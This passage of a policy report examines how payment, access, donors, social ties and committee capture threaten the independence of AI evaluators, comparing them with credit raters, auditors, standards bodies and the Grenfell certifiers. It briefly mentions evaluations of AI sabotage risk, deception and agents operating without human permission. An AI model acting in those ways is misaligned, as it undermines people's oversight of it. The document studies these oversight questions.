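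S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. This pattern strongly suggests that payment influenced the ratings, though only slightly.

Payment by issuers may also make ratings more accurate, because an issuer that pays an agency may share more private information with it. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switch and found that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely predictors of default once issuers paid them. More optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits later. On this view, S&P had been too pessimistic before 1974 because it had too little information. Better information explains less well why ratings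 rose only where the conflict of interest was greater, unless those issuers also shared the most. Payment may have both biased the ratings and given the agencies better information.

The argument also applies to AI, because a developer might be more open with an evaluator it has hired. But a fee can't be essential, since METR took no payment for its eleven weeks inside Anthropic.

Charging the people who rely on a rating doesn't guarantee an unbiased one either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), a research summary on CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that ratings paid for by investors are likely to be biased towards those investors' own positions, though scrutiny from sophisticated investors in the rated company can counteract this. Using a formal model, Stahl and Strausz (2017) found that buyers pay most for an inspection when they are least sure of a product's quality,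 so a certifier that sells to buyers profits from keeping them unsure. A certifier that sells to sellers does not have that incentive.

### Enron's auditor

A firm can also reward its certifier with other work. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen certified the energy company Enron's accounts as accurate when they were false. Strausz notes that Enron paid no direct bribes but allegedly gave Andersen lucrative additional business in return. Exposure destroyed Andersen, as one would expect from the reputation argument, but the risk of ruin had not kept it honest. One reason may be that a large firm doesn't decide as a single person, and the partners who handle a big account can have far more to lose than the firm as a whole if the client leaves.

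Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the consulting that auditors may do for clients they audit and set up a body to inspect auditors. Strausz thought that separating auditing from consulting might backfire, because an auditor with less future income has less to lose by cheating. Consulting income gives an auditor a reason to stay honest if clients buy the consulting because the public trusts the auditor, but a reason to cheat if a client can cancel its consulting contract after an unfavorable audit.

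### Laboratories that kept their standing

A paid verdict can still have value. Manufacturers routinely pay laboratories to test electrical goods, and most people use those goods without worrying. Strausz considered documented cases of capture relatively rare and thought that certifiers generally resist the pressure. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends the issuer-pays model in *Credit Rating Agencies* (2020). It argues that the model seems to produce consistently high-quality ratings and asks whether it holds lessons for the safety certification of new products.

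The successful laboratories had advantages that would be hard to reproduce for frontier AI. Underwriters Laboratories could afford to lose a client, and a manufacturer that left for a more lenient laboratory would have given up a label it needed. Another laboratory could also buy the same product and repeat the test, but repeating a frontier AI certifier's work would require the developer's consent.

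Objective measurements alone offer little protection. Gujarat's auditors were supposed to report readings from standard instruments, and they still made many of them up. German laboratory tests for mad cow disease also failed, though no one had to bribe the laboratory. In January 2002 the government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle after discovering that a certifying laboratory had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests. Strausz attributes this mainly to cost-cutting, which the producers knew about.

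Known cases are rare, but that is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people discover a certifier's errors only if someone rechecks its work. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors reported that nearly all plants met the limit for airborne particles, and the engineering colleges' own readings revealed how many did not.

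## Who pays AI evaluators, and what are the alternatives?

Most organizations that assess frontier AI are funded by donations, payments from AI companies or both, according to Brundage and colleagues. An evaluator that refuses a company's payments can still depend on the company in other ways. It may use the company's free computing credits, take donations from the company's employees, or have staff or donors who own the company's shares. It also usually needs the company's permission to see anything that isn't public.

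### Evaluators that charge

Apollo Research, which tests models mainly for deception, generally asks its clients for a fair market price. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, takes no other grants or investment from organizations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules deal with bribes and shareholdings, but a client that dislikes Apollo's findings can still decline to hire it again. Auditing firms such as Schellman and security companies such as Irregular also work commercially, so they face the same problem.

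The biggest commercial arrangement so far is between Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture, whose evaluators will work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better, but will pay for the work directly because neither exists yet.

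Accenture has many other clients, so it can probably afford to lose Anthropic's fees more easily than a small specialist could. But it has other reasons to hope for a good result. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and part of its business is helping companies and governments adopt AI. A month after the Accenture deal, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It seems doubtful that Accenture is operationally independent of Anthropic, given how heavily it relies on Claude Code.

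### Evaluators that don't charge

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its supporters include foundations, individual donors and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes one of its largest early grants, about $17 million from a group of philanthropists.

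METR has also become stricter about donations. In an earlier fundraising post, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction. But METR still uses free computing credits from the companies, and would otherwise have to pay for the computing or do less testing.

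AVERI, the institute that promotes AI auditing, sets different limits on whose funding it accepts. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists several current and former employees of frontier AI companies among the institute's donors, none of them current executives. Five developers have offered it computing credits. Another donor is AIUC, which sells AI certification and would gain if audits became common. No donor provides most of AVERI's funding, and its main work is research and advocacy, so these ties matter less than they would for a certifier.

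Transluce is a nonprofit, so it has no shareholders to satisfy. It also doesn't need any developer's consent to search the public internet for traces of AI agents, which makes that work unusually hard for a company to influence.

Donors can also bring conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces links between AI companies, the billionaires who invest in them, the charities those billionaires fund and the evaluators those charities support. METR's policy is to ask whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after reading about its staff's conflicts. Bak-Coleman thinks the same question should apply to the whole network, and asks how people would react if the investors owned oil or tobacco companies instead. Bak-Coleman's second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), criticizes the independence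 rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, for letting donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Bak-Coleman shows that these links exist but doesn't show that any of them changed a finding. METR's harsh reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are some evidence against a strong effect on findings. Disclosing donors' shareholdings would still take little effort, and without it outsiders can't judge how serious the conflict of interest is.

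### Access as a form of payment

The evidence that access affects evaluators' decisions is better, because METR has described this itself. In February and March 2026, it studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and other non-public information. The companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

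The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also lists the concessions METR made. A company could leave the study unannounced at any point before it approved the release of its information. Companies could redact non-public details, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the need for good working relationships had influenced the study's design and some smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

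METR stands by its conclusions, and an evaluator is right to leave out claims it can't defend. But readers can't tell whether another company joined the study and then withdrew. Although METR took no money from these companies, it still had to consider whether they would let it evaluate them again.

Some evaluators have more freedom. Buck, who works at Redwood Research, says it doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers, and that losing those relationships would be disappointing but wouldn't threaten its existence. Another option is to give a company a bad mark when it refuses access, so that it doesn't benefit from secrecy. But Buck notes that when a website called AI Lab Watch rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little, some Google DeepMind employees took the ratings less seriously.

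### What a replacement would have to do

In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues discuss having insurers, regulators, business customers or the industry as a whole pay for audits instead of the company being audited. They do not yet recommend any of these alternatives because there is little evidence about how well they work.

A good replacement would let an evaluator fail a client without ruining itself financially. It would also pay for in-depth assessments, which are uncommon now. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators seldom get more than a few weeks for an assessment and often get only days, while aviation certification takes months. The funding would have to continue after an election or a donor's change of mind.

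| Who pays | Can the evaluator afford to fail a client? | Does the money cover deep work? | Does it survive a change in politics or donors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, directly | Only if it has plenty of other income | If the developer wants it | Yes, while the developer is willing |
| Developers, through an opt-in fund | More easily, though the developer can leave the fund | If enough developers join | Doubtful if a federal body runs it |
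| Insurers | Usually | For risks they cover | Fairly well |
| Buyers | Usually | Rarely, unless they share the cost | Fairly well |
| Philanthropists | Yes | Yes, with large donors | Only with several independent donors |
| Governments | Yes, unless officials favor the developer | Yes, if they budget for it | Poorly with one government, better with several |

### A common fund with assigned evaluators

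The most detailed plan for a common fund is *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh (Federation of American Scientists, September 2026). It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors. Developers that opted in would pay a fee to support the system. When a participating developer needed an audit, the clearinghouse would assign the auditor, so the developer could not pick a lenient one or threaten to replace a strict one.

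Suppose six developers pay equal amounts for audits, and three evaluators each audit two of them. If developers pay directly and one leaves after a bad result, its evaluator loses half its income. If the money goes through a fund that spreads the loss equally, each evaluator loses only a sixth of its income. If the fee were compulsory, the developer couldn't leave and no evaluator would lose income. The opt-in fee is therefore the weakest part of the plan, because a developer that expects a bad audit has the most reason to stay out.

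Assigning evaluators at random, as in Gujarat, would also be harder because AI evaluators specialize. For biological risks, for example, SecureBio and perhaps one other evaluator may be the only suitable candidates. The clearinghouse would often have to choose the evaluator itself, which would give evaluators a reason to please it.

Funding for in-depth work need not be a problem. Brundage and colleagues think that a small levy could, in some cases, pay for many more audits. A 0.1% levy on a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would raise $50 million a year, about three times METR's $17 million grant.

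Politics is a bigger worry. Garcia and Siegel Singh see the *Slaughter* and *Loper Bright* decisions as a reason to have private auditors do the work under federal oversight. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body with power over which auditors get work, so a president who controlled it might be able to protect a favored company without interfering in any audit.

### Insurers and buyers

An insurer could pay for an evaluation before deciding whether to cover a developer and how much to charge. The insurer would choose the evaluator and would normally want to know about any problems, like the insurers that backed Underwriters Laboratories and those that fund car crash tests today. Brundage and colleagues think this option deserves particular attention.

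An insurer cares about the losses it covers, which can be a small part of the harm. If a policy pays at most $100 million and an AI system causes $10 billion of damage, the insurer bears at most 1% of the cost. It would sensibly spend much more of its testing budget on common, moderate losses, such as those from a customer-service agent giving bad advice, than on catastrophes. An insurer has no reason to pay anyone to measure a risk it excludes from its policies. Brundage and colleagues also urge governments to settle insurers' requests about excluding AI risks.

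An insurer may also care more about selling policies than finding faults, at least until claims arrive. It has little reason to publish what it learns, because understanding the risk better gives it an advantage over competitors. A relying party would then know only that the developer had insurance.

Buyers such as hospitals and banks could hire evaluators themselves. No single developer would control the evaluator's income, and a large buyer could make the evaluator's access a condition of its contract with the developer. The main problem is sharing the cost. If 100 hospitals split the cost of a $10 million assessment, each pays $100,000, but each would rather let the other 99 pay and then read the report. A hospital would also mostly want to know how a model performs in a hospital, so it has little reason to pay for an investigation of models that the developer uses only internally.

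Buyers don't always want bad news about a model either. A company that has already reorganized its work around one would find it expensive to switch, so it may prefer a lenient evaluator.

### Donors and governments

Donors can pay for work that no customer would order, and they have no contract with the developer to lose. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic show how much access a donor-funded evaluator can get. But good researchers are expensive. Barnes wrote that METR had to compete with AI companies for staff and that fundraising limited how many people it could hire.

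Large gifts solve that problem but can make an organization dependent on one donor. In *Funders*, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, lists at least $34.6 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026. That doesn't mean Coefficient Giving interferes with its research. But if an evaluator with similar funding lost its main donor, it might have to lay off much of its staff, whatever the quality of its work.

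Donors' wealth may also rise with the value of the companies under evaluation. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund that, if stockholders approve, will start with a commitment of 5% of Anthropic's shares. The board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits, and if an evaluator came to rely on it, a damaging report on Anthropic could reduce the money available for the evaluator's future grants. METR's refusal of money from AI companies would presumably rule out a grant from this fund, but other evaluators have different rules.

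Governments could pay private evaluators through grants or contracts, as Britain and the European Union already do on a small scale with METR. Officials would choose the evaluator, and developers would have no say in its budget. The money could be substantial. Brundage and colleagues put the AI Security Institute's funding at £66 million a year, so even a tenth of a budget that size would provide £6.6 million for outside work.

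Public funding creates a new conflict of interest, this time with the government. A government may use a developer's models or want a domestic company to succeed, and it can let an evaluator's contract lapse after an awkward finding. An evaluator funded by several governments and private donors is less exposed to this pressure than one that depends on a single ministry. Public funding also doesn't give evaluators access to developers' systems and records unless the government requires developers to provide it.

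## Can certifiers be captured?

A certifier that never takes money from a developer can still be captured. The developer's staff may sit on the committee that writes the standard, and people may move between jobs at the certifier and the developer. Both sides may share assumptions that neither questions. A government may also press a certifier to pass a favored company or fail an unpopular one.

### A letter from the boiler committee

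Most states had written ASME's boiler code into law, so a company could do a lot of damage by influencing how ASME interpreted it. By 1971, McDonnell & Miller had long been the leading maker of low-water fuel cutoffs, which turn off a boiler's burner if the water gets dangerously low. A small competitor, Hydrolevel, was winning customers with a new design that included a time delay.

A subcommittee of volunteers interpreted that part of the code. Its vice-chairman, John James, was a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller. Its chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive at the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, and Quimbee's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation* describes him as closely associated with McDonnell & Miller. The two men helped McDonnell & Miller write a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff passed the question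 to Hardin, who drafted the answer. The reply, on ASME letterhead, implied that a delay could be dangerous, and McDonnell & Miller used it to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

Hydrolevel sued all three organizations. McDonnell & Miller and Hartford settled, but ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that ASME was liable anyway, because Hardin and James had appeared to act on its behalf. The majority reasoned that ASME was in the best position to prevent such abuses and would take more care if it had to pay for them. After a second trial on damages, the case settled for $4.75 million.

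Controlling one interpretation was enough, so nobody had to change the code itself. Hartford's involvement also casts doubt on the idea that insurers keep certifiers honest, because one of its executives helped a manufacturer even though the company stood to pay for boiler explosions.

The Department of Justice (1970) had already sued ASME and the National Board, alleging that their rules and activities unreasonably restrained imports of foreign boilers.

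### 230 new members

The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law with little or no change. In 1980 its members voted on whether to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, had proposed the change, and one of the association's expert panels had approved it. Makers of steel conduit stood to lose sales if the change passed.

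The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and spent more than $100,000 on their memberships and attendance. Allied Tube, the largest steel conduit maker, recruited 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board rejected Indian Head's appeal because the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them.

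American competition law generally doesn't punish companies for lobbying a legislature, even to hurt a rival. Allied Tube argued that this protection covered its conduct because governments would adopt the code, but the Supreme Court disagreed, seven to two, in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). A private association whose members have money at stake is not a legislature, so Allied Tube was liable for packing the vote. A jury had put Indian Head's lost profits at $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. The association now requires 180 days of membership before people can vote on its standards.

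Both victims had lost business, which gave them grounds to sue under competition law. For AI, the greater danger is probably that a committee will make a safety standard too weak. That may not cause any company to lose business, and the people endangered may never learn that the standard could have been stricter.

### Who writes the AI standards?

A joint committee of two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, writes the technical standards for the EU AI Act. The committee, JTC 21, has considerable power because the law presumes that a company meets a requirement if it follows the official standard for it. National standards bodies send the experts and cast the votes. SC 42, the international committee behind ISO/IEC 42001, also works through national bodies. A list of the countries on either committee therefore doesn't show who employs the people who draft the standards.

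*Bias Baked In* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies or consultancies, while roughly a tenth came from civil society. The count doesn't show that anybody weakened a standard. Company engineers often know the most about how AI systems fail, and a small software firm may want different rules from Microsoft. But drafting standards takes years of meetings, and a large company can pay its employees to attend while a consumer group may struggle to send one person. European organizations representing consumers and workers can join the discussions but have no vote.

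The EU has tried to limit companies' direct control over standards. Since a 2022 reform, only delegates of national standards bodies may make the main decisions on standards that the European Commission requests. A company can still influence its national delegation, but it would have to influence delegations from several countries to be sure of winning a vote.

An aspiring certifier can also help write the law that creates its role. Fathom sponsored California's SB 813, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes Fathom as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO", the bill's term at the time for an approved private certifier. Fathom had told the committee that only a handful of organizations were likely to qualify, and that it was one of them. The bill required the attorney general to consider an applicant's independence from the AI industry but set no threshold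 for it. Applicants would have audited their own independence each year.

In Fathom's defense, an organization that understands a new field may be well placed to design rules for it, and wanting to be a certifier isn't proof of bad faith. The bill also let the attorney general revoke a certifier's approval if it lost its independence. But that power wouldn't have helped if the conditions for approval had favored Fathom from the start. Fathom could have removed most of the doubt by promising not to apply for approval.

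### Grenfell Tower

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people in June 2017. It spread quickly up the outside of the building because a recent renovation had added combustible cladding and insulation. Two private bodies had helped give the market confidence in such products. The British Board of Agrément (BBA) issues certificates for construction products, and the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a government laboratory until 1997, tests how they burn.

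The public inquiry's final report, in September 2024, blamed "systematic dishonesty" by the manufacturers. It also found serious failures at the BBA and BRE.

| Product | What the manufacturer did | What the certifier or laboratory did |
|---|---|---|
| Arconic's cladding panels | Withheld tests showing that panels folded into "cassettes" burned much worse than flat, riveted ones | The BBA certified the panels without making sure it had test results for both forms |
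| Celotex's insulation, the main type on the tower | Added fire-resistant boards to the test wall and concealed them from the market | BRE carried out the test and left the boards out of its report |
| Kingspan's insulation, present in smaller amounts | Kept relying on a 2005 test after changing the product and getting bad results in later tests | The BBA issued a certificate with untrue statements about how the product behaved in a fire |

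The BBA failed partly because it trusted its client, Arconic, which deceived it. The inquiry thought more careful checks would have made the deception much harder, and it criticized the BBA's "ingrained willingness to accommodate customers". BRE's failure in the Celotex test was worse, because the inquiry concluded that BRE had been complicit. BRE staff had also compromised their independence by advising Celotex and Kingspan on how to meet the test criteria.

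Fees were part of the problem, since both bodies wanted to keep their customers. But staff became too helpful even without bribes, because they had come to see their job as getting a client's product through the process. The people who would live behind that product were not involved.

In 2001 BRE also tested cladding for the government. The cladding had the same type of plastic core as Grenfell's and burned violently, but the government neither published the results nor tightened the rules. Accurate tests can fail to protect people if the laboratory's client, whether a company or a ministry, controls what the laboratory may publish.

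In February 2025 the government accepted all 58 of the inquiry's recommendations, nine of them only in principle. The inquiry had wanted a single construction regulator that would also test products and issue certificates. The government agreed to create the regulator but not to give it those two jobs, because it thought doing so would create a new conflict of interest. It proposed closer oversight of the private bodies instead.

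### METR's friends and former colleagues

Much of the argument over AI evaluators' independence in 2026 has been about METR. In September, Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just moved to METR. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

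Critics also object to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many effective altruists worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, and some have close connections to Anthropic. Gyges points to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR thanked him in some of its early work, and several prominent METR employees used to hold prominent roles at Coefficient Giving. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it had to meet the standard for financial auditors, who can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

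METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended, and that it takes no funding from frontier developers. The timing resolves the most direct concern, though under a strict conflict rule it would also matter when discussions about the board seat began. METR tries to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its assessments.

METR's defenders argue more broadly that AI research has always been a small field where everybody knows everybody. Barnes wrote that METR has to judge increasingly complex safety arguments that depend on details of how companies train their models, so it needs staff who might otherwise work at those companies. An evaluator with no ties to the industry might have no staff who have trained a large model.

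This is a good reason to hire former employees of AI companies, but it doesn't justify every tie. METR could move to its own office without losing any expertise. It could also keep people off investigations of companies where their spouses or close friends work, although with a staff of about 35 it would sometimes have to work without the best-qualified person.

Research on other professions suggests that the jobs people hope to get next deserve more attention than the ones they have left. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found that credit analysts who went to work for a company they rated had inflated its ratings before they moved. But in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan and colleagues found that government lawyers who later joined law firms defending companies tended to have been tougher enforcers, perhaps to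 show off their skill. AI evaluators could face either incentive, since a company might hire a tough evaluator for their ability or prefer one who had been easy to work with.

METR's published findings don't look like those of a captured evaluator, but they don't settle the matter. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models was low. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. METR attributes much of the drop to improvements in Anthropic's report, which a good review should prompt, but an outsider can't easily rule out that METR also softened. Its reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 were much harsher, and ABC News covered the November assessment under an unflattering headline, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development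 amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

A shared outlook would be harder to detect, because it affects which questions an evaluator asks. METR's 2025 review largely followed the structure of Anthropic's own case, which considered nine ways a model might commit sabotage. The review did not cover politically biased output or help for novices who want to make biological weapons. METR was open about this, and no review can cover everything. But if developers and evaluators all worry mainly about AI escaping human control, they could do excellent work on that and neglect harms that worry other people more.

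A shared outlook could also make an evaluator too alarmed instead of too lenient. According to Curi, one former Trump adviser suggested the programmer John Carmack as an evaluator. The White House officials who distrust the existing safety groups may want someone more independent, but they may also want someone less worried about AI. An evaluator that hoped for official approval would then have a reason to sound less worried. Replacing METR because of its ties to one movement could leave the next evaluator dependent on whoever holds office.

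### Evaluators inside the company

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing evaluators even closer to the companies. He wants every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Amodei's reason is that although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

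Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the first team, six METR employees, has access to internal tools, company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Under the reported terms, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in certain categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the redaction covers.

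In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko asked two specialists about the plan. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, worries that evaluators with a badge and a desk will go to the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticize people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also distrust the redactions. Amodei has ruled out redacting a finding merely because it is unfavorable, but Edwards expects decisions about what to redact to be political and commercial.

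Amodei compares the plan to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. That precedent also supports his critics. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor, to review its supervision of banks. In his 2009 report, Beim found that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks and too slow to press them about problems. Bank supervisors also have legal powers that METR lacks, and Gyges notes that Anthropic could end METR's access.

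But Chiodo's own advice suggests why an evaluator might want to work inside the company. He told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. An evaluator who talks to engineers every day may hear that a test was rushed, or that a worrying result was left out of a report. A visitor who sees only what the company prepares is less likely to befriend the staff, but also less likely to learn about such problems.

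Embedding seems worth the risk if the embedded staff don't write the final conclusions. For example, METR could rotate its embedded staff every six months, have colleagues who have never worked at Anthropic review the evidence and write the conclusions, and publish any disagreement between the two groups. Beim's findings suggest that good intentions would not be enough without safeguards like these.

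The practice is already spreading, although Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed including embedded evaluators in legislation. A legal requirement could stop a company from expelling an evaluator it disliked, but it would not stop evaluators from socializing with the company's staff.

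Some critics think evaluators can do harm even when their work is honest. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that until evaluators can stop a dangerous release, they mostly help companies with their public relations. One reply is that AI will be easier to regulate if competent evaluators already exist, because lawmakers will then only have to make their work compulsory. Both could be true, and the public relations problem gets worse the longer evaluation stays voluntary.

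### Which safeguards would help?

A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between a certifier and a company it judges. Since 2002, American law has barred an accounting firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top financial executives worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. A general ban on hiring from AI companies would do too much harm in a field this small, but narrower restrictions would do much less. A former Anthropic employee could spend their first two years at METR assessing Google and OpenAI, and an evaluator who had just assessed Anthropic could agree not to take a job there for a year. Judging by the credit analysts, the second restriction probably matters more.

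Public registers of interests are cheap, so there is little excuse for not having them. A useful register would list each evaluator's shares, past employers and job negotiations, and any close family members who work for a developer. METR already discloses conflicts in its reports, but one register for all evaluators would let outsiders compare disclosures and notice omissions. Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict, though, and readers who learn that an investigator is married to a board member still have to guess whether the marriage affected the investigation.

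Mixed committees make it harder for one group to write a standard alone. The American National Standards Institute, which approves the procedures of many US standards bodies, traditionally expects no single interest group to hold more than a third of the seats on a committee for a safety standard. But balance on the main committee is not enough. An expert panel had approved the plastic conduit proposal before the steel companies packed the final vote, and Hardin answered the letter about Hydrolevel's cutoff without consulting the full subcommittee. An AI standards body would also need to keep any one group from controlling its votes, interpretations and appeals. It would need to pay for consumer groups and independent researchers to take part, or their seats may stay empty.

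Rival evaluators can expose each other's mistakes, but only if they don't all make the same ones. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. If they always miss the same faults, it is still 20%. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture and is in early discussions with Hugging Face, so its evaluators would at least come from different backgrounds. It would help if some of them had no connection to effective altruism and some did not sell AI services.

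Elon Musk has suggested having American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Competitors have the expertise to find faults and a strong incentive to look for them. They also have an incentive to invent or exaggerate faults, as McDonnell & Miller did, and to copy what they see. Their findings could still be useful as leads for somebody else to check, but competitors should not decide whether a model passes.

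## Who checks the certifiers?

Cooling-off periods and registers of interests work only if somebody enforces them, as accreditors and government inspectors do in older fields. Their record suggests that they find a lot of bad work when they repeat some of the certifiers' checks, but are slow to disqualify anyone.

### Following one certificate up the chain

If a software company in Leeds hires BSI to certify it against ISO/IEC 42001, BSI has to follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. Other standards in the same family cover testing laboratories (ISO/IEC 17025), product certifiers (ISO/IEC 17065) and accreditors (ISO/IEC 17011).

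The British accreditor, UKAS, checks BSI in two ways. In an office assessment, UKAS assessors read a sample of client files to see whether the auditors were qualified, whether they spent enough time with the client, and whether somebody who took no part in the audit made the final decision. In a witnessed audit, a UKAS assessor goes with BSI's auditors to a client and watches them work.

An assessor learns much more from watching an audit than from reading its file, but an accreditor can watch only a few. If 2% of a certifier's audits are careless and the accreditor watches ten, chosen at random, it has about an 18% chance of seeing any careless ones. The real chance is probably lower, because auditors take more care when an assessor is watching. The engineers who rechecked pollution readings in Gujarat avoided this problem by coming unannounced, after the auditors had left.

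Other accreditors check UKAS. Every few years, a team from abroad visits its office and watches its assessors at work. Accreditors that pass this peer review recognize each other's accreditations, so a customer in Japan can rely on BSI's certificate without knowing anything about UKAS. The International Accreditation Forum built the worldwide agreement for management-system certificates, and in June 2025 it also joined a consortium that promotes accredited certification for AI (IAF, 2025). Peer reviewers have some reason to be lenient, since they will be reviewed too. But a lax accreditor makes everyone's certificates less believable, so the others also have a reason to be strict, much as kosher agencies do.

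The chain ends with the British government, which appointed UKAS as the country's only national accreditation body. Each EU country also appoints one. In the United States several private accreditors compete, so a chain there may end with the peer reviewers unless a government agency has decided which accreditors to accept.

BSI looked at the Leeds company's procedures, UKAS looked at BSI's, and the foreign accreditors looked at UKAS's, but none of them tested the company's AI. UKAS can suspend or withdraw BSI's accreditation, but a certifier without accreditation can usually still sell certificates to customers who don't ask about it.

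### Test laboratories and financial auditors

American government agencies supervise private checkers more directly. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires many kinds of workplace electrical equipment to carry the mark of a laboratory it has recognized. Its rules once named only Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual, an insurers' laboratory, but since 1988 any laboratory has been able to apply for recognition.

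OSHA checks that a laboratory is independent of the manufacturers and sellers, that it has suitable staff and equipment, and that it inspects the factories whose products it certifies. Recognition covers particular sites and test standards, so a laboratory recognized for testing one kind of equipment can't use that recognition to certify another. Initial recognition lasts five years, and OSHA audits the laboratories and can revoke their recognition.

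It is hard to say how well this catches bad laboratories, because OSHA doesn't test products itself and publishes no rate of faulty certifications. Scandals have been rare, but that could be because the laboratories are good or because few people recheck their work.

The evidence about financial auditors is much better. After the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that writes auditing standards and inspects audit firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, appoints the board's members and approves its standards and budget. Most of the board's money comes from a compulsory levy on listed companies, so an audit firm that dislikes an inspection can't cut its funding. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once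 every three years.

Inspectors from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board choose particular audits and review the auditors' working papers. In 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. That share fell to 39% in 2024. For the four largest firms, it fell from 26% to 20%.

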